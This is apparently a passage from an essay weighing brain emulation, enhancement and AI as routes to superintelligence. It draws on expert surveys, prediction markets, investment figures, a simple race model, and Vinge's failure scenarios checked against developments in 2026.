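The wording matters even more for routes that don't involve a machine. Müller and Bostrom asked about machine intelligence, so nobody could answer that enhanced humans would come first. We can use their survey to compare emulation with other kinds of AI, but it provides almost no information about genetic enhancement or implants. It would be more useful to ask geneticists, neuroscientists, roboticists and AI researchers about every route, and check whether they rate their own field more highly than outsiders do.

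### Forecasts since then

One recent forecast compares emulation with AI directly. Hanson bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that emulations would come before AGI built from scratch. Barnett posted a question about the bet on the prediction site Metaculus, where 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning as of October 2024. In the 2011 poll, a quarter of respondents had expected an emulation. The two groups and questions differ too much to measure a change of opinion, but nothing since 2011 has given forecasters much reason to consider emulation more likely.

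Forecast dates also affect the ranking, because they show how much time the slower paths have. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND research organisation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the latest large expert survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, down from 2060 in a survey a year earlier. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power now centre on the 2030s.

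A simple model of a race shows why earlier dates for AI hurt emulation even if nothing has gone wrong in brain science. Suppose each route has a constant chance of succeeding every year and doesn't affect the other. If the median wait is $M_A$ years for AI and $M_E$ years for emulation, then

$$P(\text{emulation first}) = \frac{M_A}{M_A + M_E}$$

With a median wait of 40 years, emulation has a 34% chance of arriving before AI if AI's median is 2047, 21 years away, and a 17% chance if AI's median is 2034. For the chance to fall to 3%, emulation's median wait would have to be about 32 times AI's. But the model overstates emulation's chances, because it treats emulation as equally likely to arrive next year and in 2060, and nobody could scan and run a human brain next year. Someone can therefore give a low estimate without thinking emulation is centuries away.

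The exact dates deserve little weight. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording the same question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, and the median survey answer for full automation of labour is 2116. There are also no past AGI forecasts with known outcomes to show which method works best. But the forecasts have moved in the same direction under several methods and definitions, which is better evidence than any single date.

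### What investment can tell us

AI receives far more money and attention than any other route to superhuman minds. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The $252 million that Merge Labs raised in January 2026 is large for a brain-interface start-up but small for a leading AI company. Exact comparisons are difficult because the same money often supports several routes. A better chip helps AI, robots and emulation, and most spending on genetics and implants is meant to treat disease.

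Sarma and colleagues count investment among the more informative signals because investors are informed and stand to lose money. But investors are mostly betting on profit. An AI that can do a tenth of an office job already has customers, while a tenth of a human brain emulation has none. An investor who expected AI and brain emulation to reach human level in the same year could still sensibly put nearly all her money into AI.

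Investment is much better evidence of which route people expect to be profitable than of whether that route can lead to superintelligence. It also changes the odds, because the route with the most money can try more ideas and build more hardware. AI's lead over emulation in investment is partly evidence that AI was more promising and partly a reason AI is now more likely to reach superintelligence first.

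Revenue is a better test of what already works. Hanson suggested tracking how much the world pays for AI compared with human labour, and worrying about AI displacing people once AI's share is high. That share is still small. But an AI company can use its own models to speed up its research without selling that work, so AI could improve very quickly before its share of world income rose much.

### How the routes affect one another

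In 1993 Vinge expected advances in AI and amplification to help each other. They have, though not equally. AI now traces neurons for brain mappers and decodes signals from implants, and it may improve genetic prediction. The largest contribution in the other direction came from the Internet, one of Vinge's amplification projects. People used it to share an enormous amount of writing, which AI developers later used to train language models. The network route has thus greatly advanced the AI route, although no network has woken up.

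Enhanced people could also speed up AI, but that help would come decades later, which tends to increase AI's lead. AI's help could put emulation ahead only if it sped up brain science much more than it sped up AI research, for example because AI research had stalled.

These interactions make it harder to say which route comes first. Suppose an AI designs the microscopes, traces the neurons and fits the equations, and the resulting emulation is the first mind to exceed human ability. Hanson would win his bet, but AI would have done most of the work.

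### Could every path fail?

In 1993, Vinge wrote that we might never see a singularity if either the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle was right, and he described what that future would look like. Penrose argues that human understanding isn't computation, and Searle argues that running a program isn't enough to understand anything. Penrose's argument would undermine the AI and emulation paths but not genetic enhancement. Searle's seems less damaging to any of them, since a machine that understood nothing might still design better machines.

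In his 2007 talk, Vinge imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody works out how to write the software a singularity would need. Large software projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers then have no use for better computers, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends before it reaches physical limits. By 2040, the singularity still hasn't happened. Vinge nevertheless considered a singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. The table compares his signs of failure with what has happened.

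| Sign that no singularity is coming | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s | Processor clock speeds did, but computing power per dollar kept rising |
| Only human engineers can create software | AI writes much of the code at leading AI companies, with people directing it |
| Demand for more advanced hardware falls | AI companies keep buying more advanced chips |
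| Huge databases exist, but no software can exploit them | Language models learn from a large part of the world's written text |
| Big automation projects fail spectacularly | Some have, including Robodebt, though bad law mattered more there than bad software |

The failure scenario has held up poorly so far. That doesn't rule out a later failure, because Vinge's signs only describe software that never becomes good enough to be useful. AI could be very useful and still never become able to design its own successors.

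In a 2011 article, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave another reason for doubt. They argued that smarter software would require a scientific understanding of human thought, and that this understanding gets harder to extend the deeper researchers go, a problem they called the complexity brake. It describes the difficulties of brain emulation well, but AI developers have so far got around it the same way they got around Vinge's premise about finding out what we really are.

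The physicist Theodore Modis argues more broadly from trends that what looks like endless acceleration is often the lower half of an S-shaped curve, and that the pace of important change should peak and then fall. But the lower half of an S-curve looks almost the same whether the top is near or far, so we can't predict when the slowdown will come from the shape alone. His forecast is also hard to check because people disagree about which changes are important. The doubled pace at Anthropic is evidence against a current slowdown in AI, though a general slowdown could still follow.

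Outright disbelief may have become less common among people who work on AI. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 participants voted that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% that it would take more than 50 years. In their own survey, only 4% said the chance of a machine able to do most human jobs would never reach 50%, though this was an easier target and the respondents were different people. The 18% who said no method would ever contribute are hard to interpret, because most of them must still have given a date by which they thought such a machine had an even chance of existing.

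The more serious doubts today are about whether a runaway would happen. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, describes a white paper published that September by the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist and others. They warn that AI which automates its own development might make a year's progress in weeks. But they call this far from certain, because computing limits, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. Several of them help run AI companies, so their list of obstacles is more persuasive than a similar list from critics.

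Most forecasters in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study of the American economy, don't expect a runaway this decade. The study compares forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in each group expects much better AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, which would double an economy in 28 years. A summary of the study reports that economists gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress. The survey closed at the end of February 2026, so participants didn't know about the doubling that METR reported that autumn.
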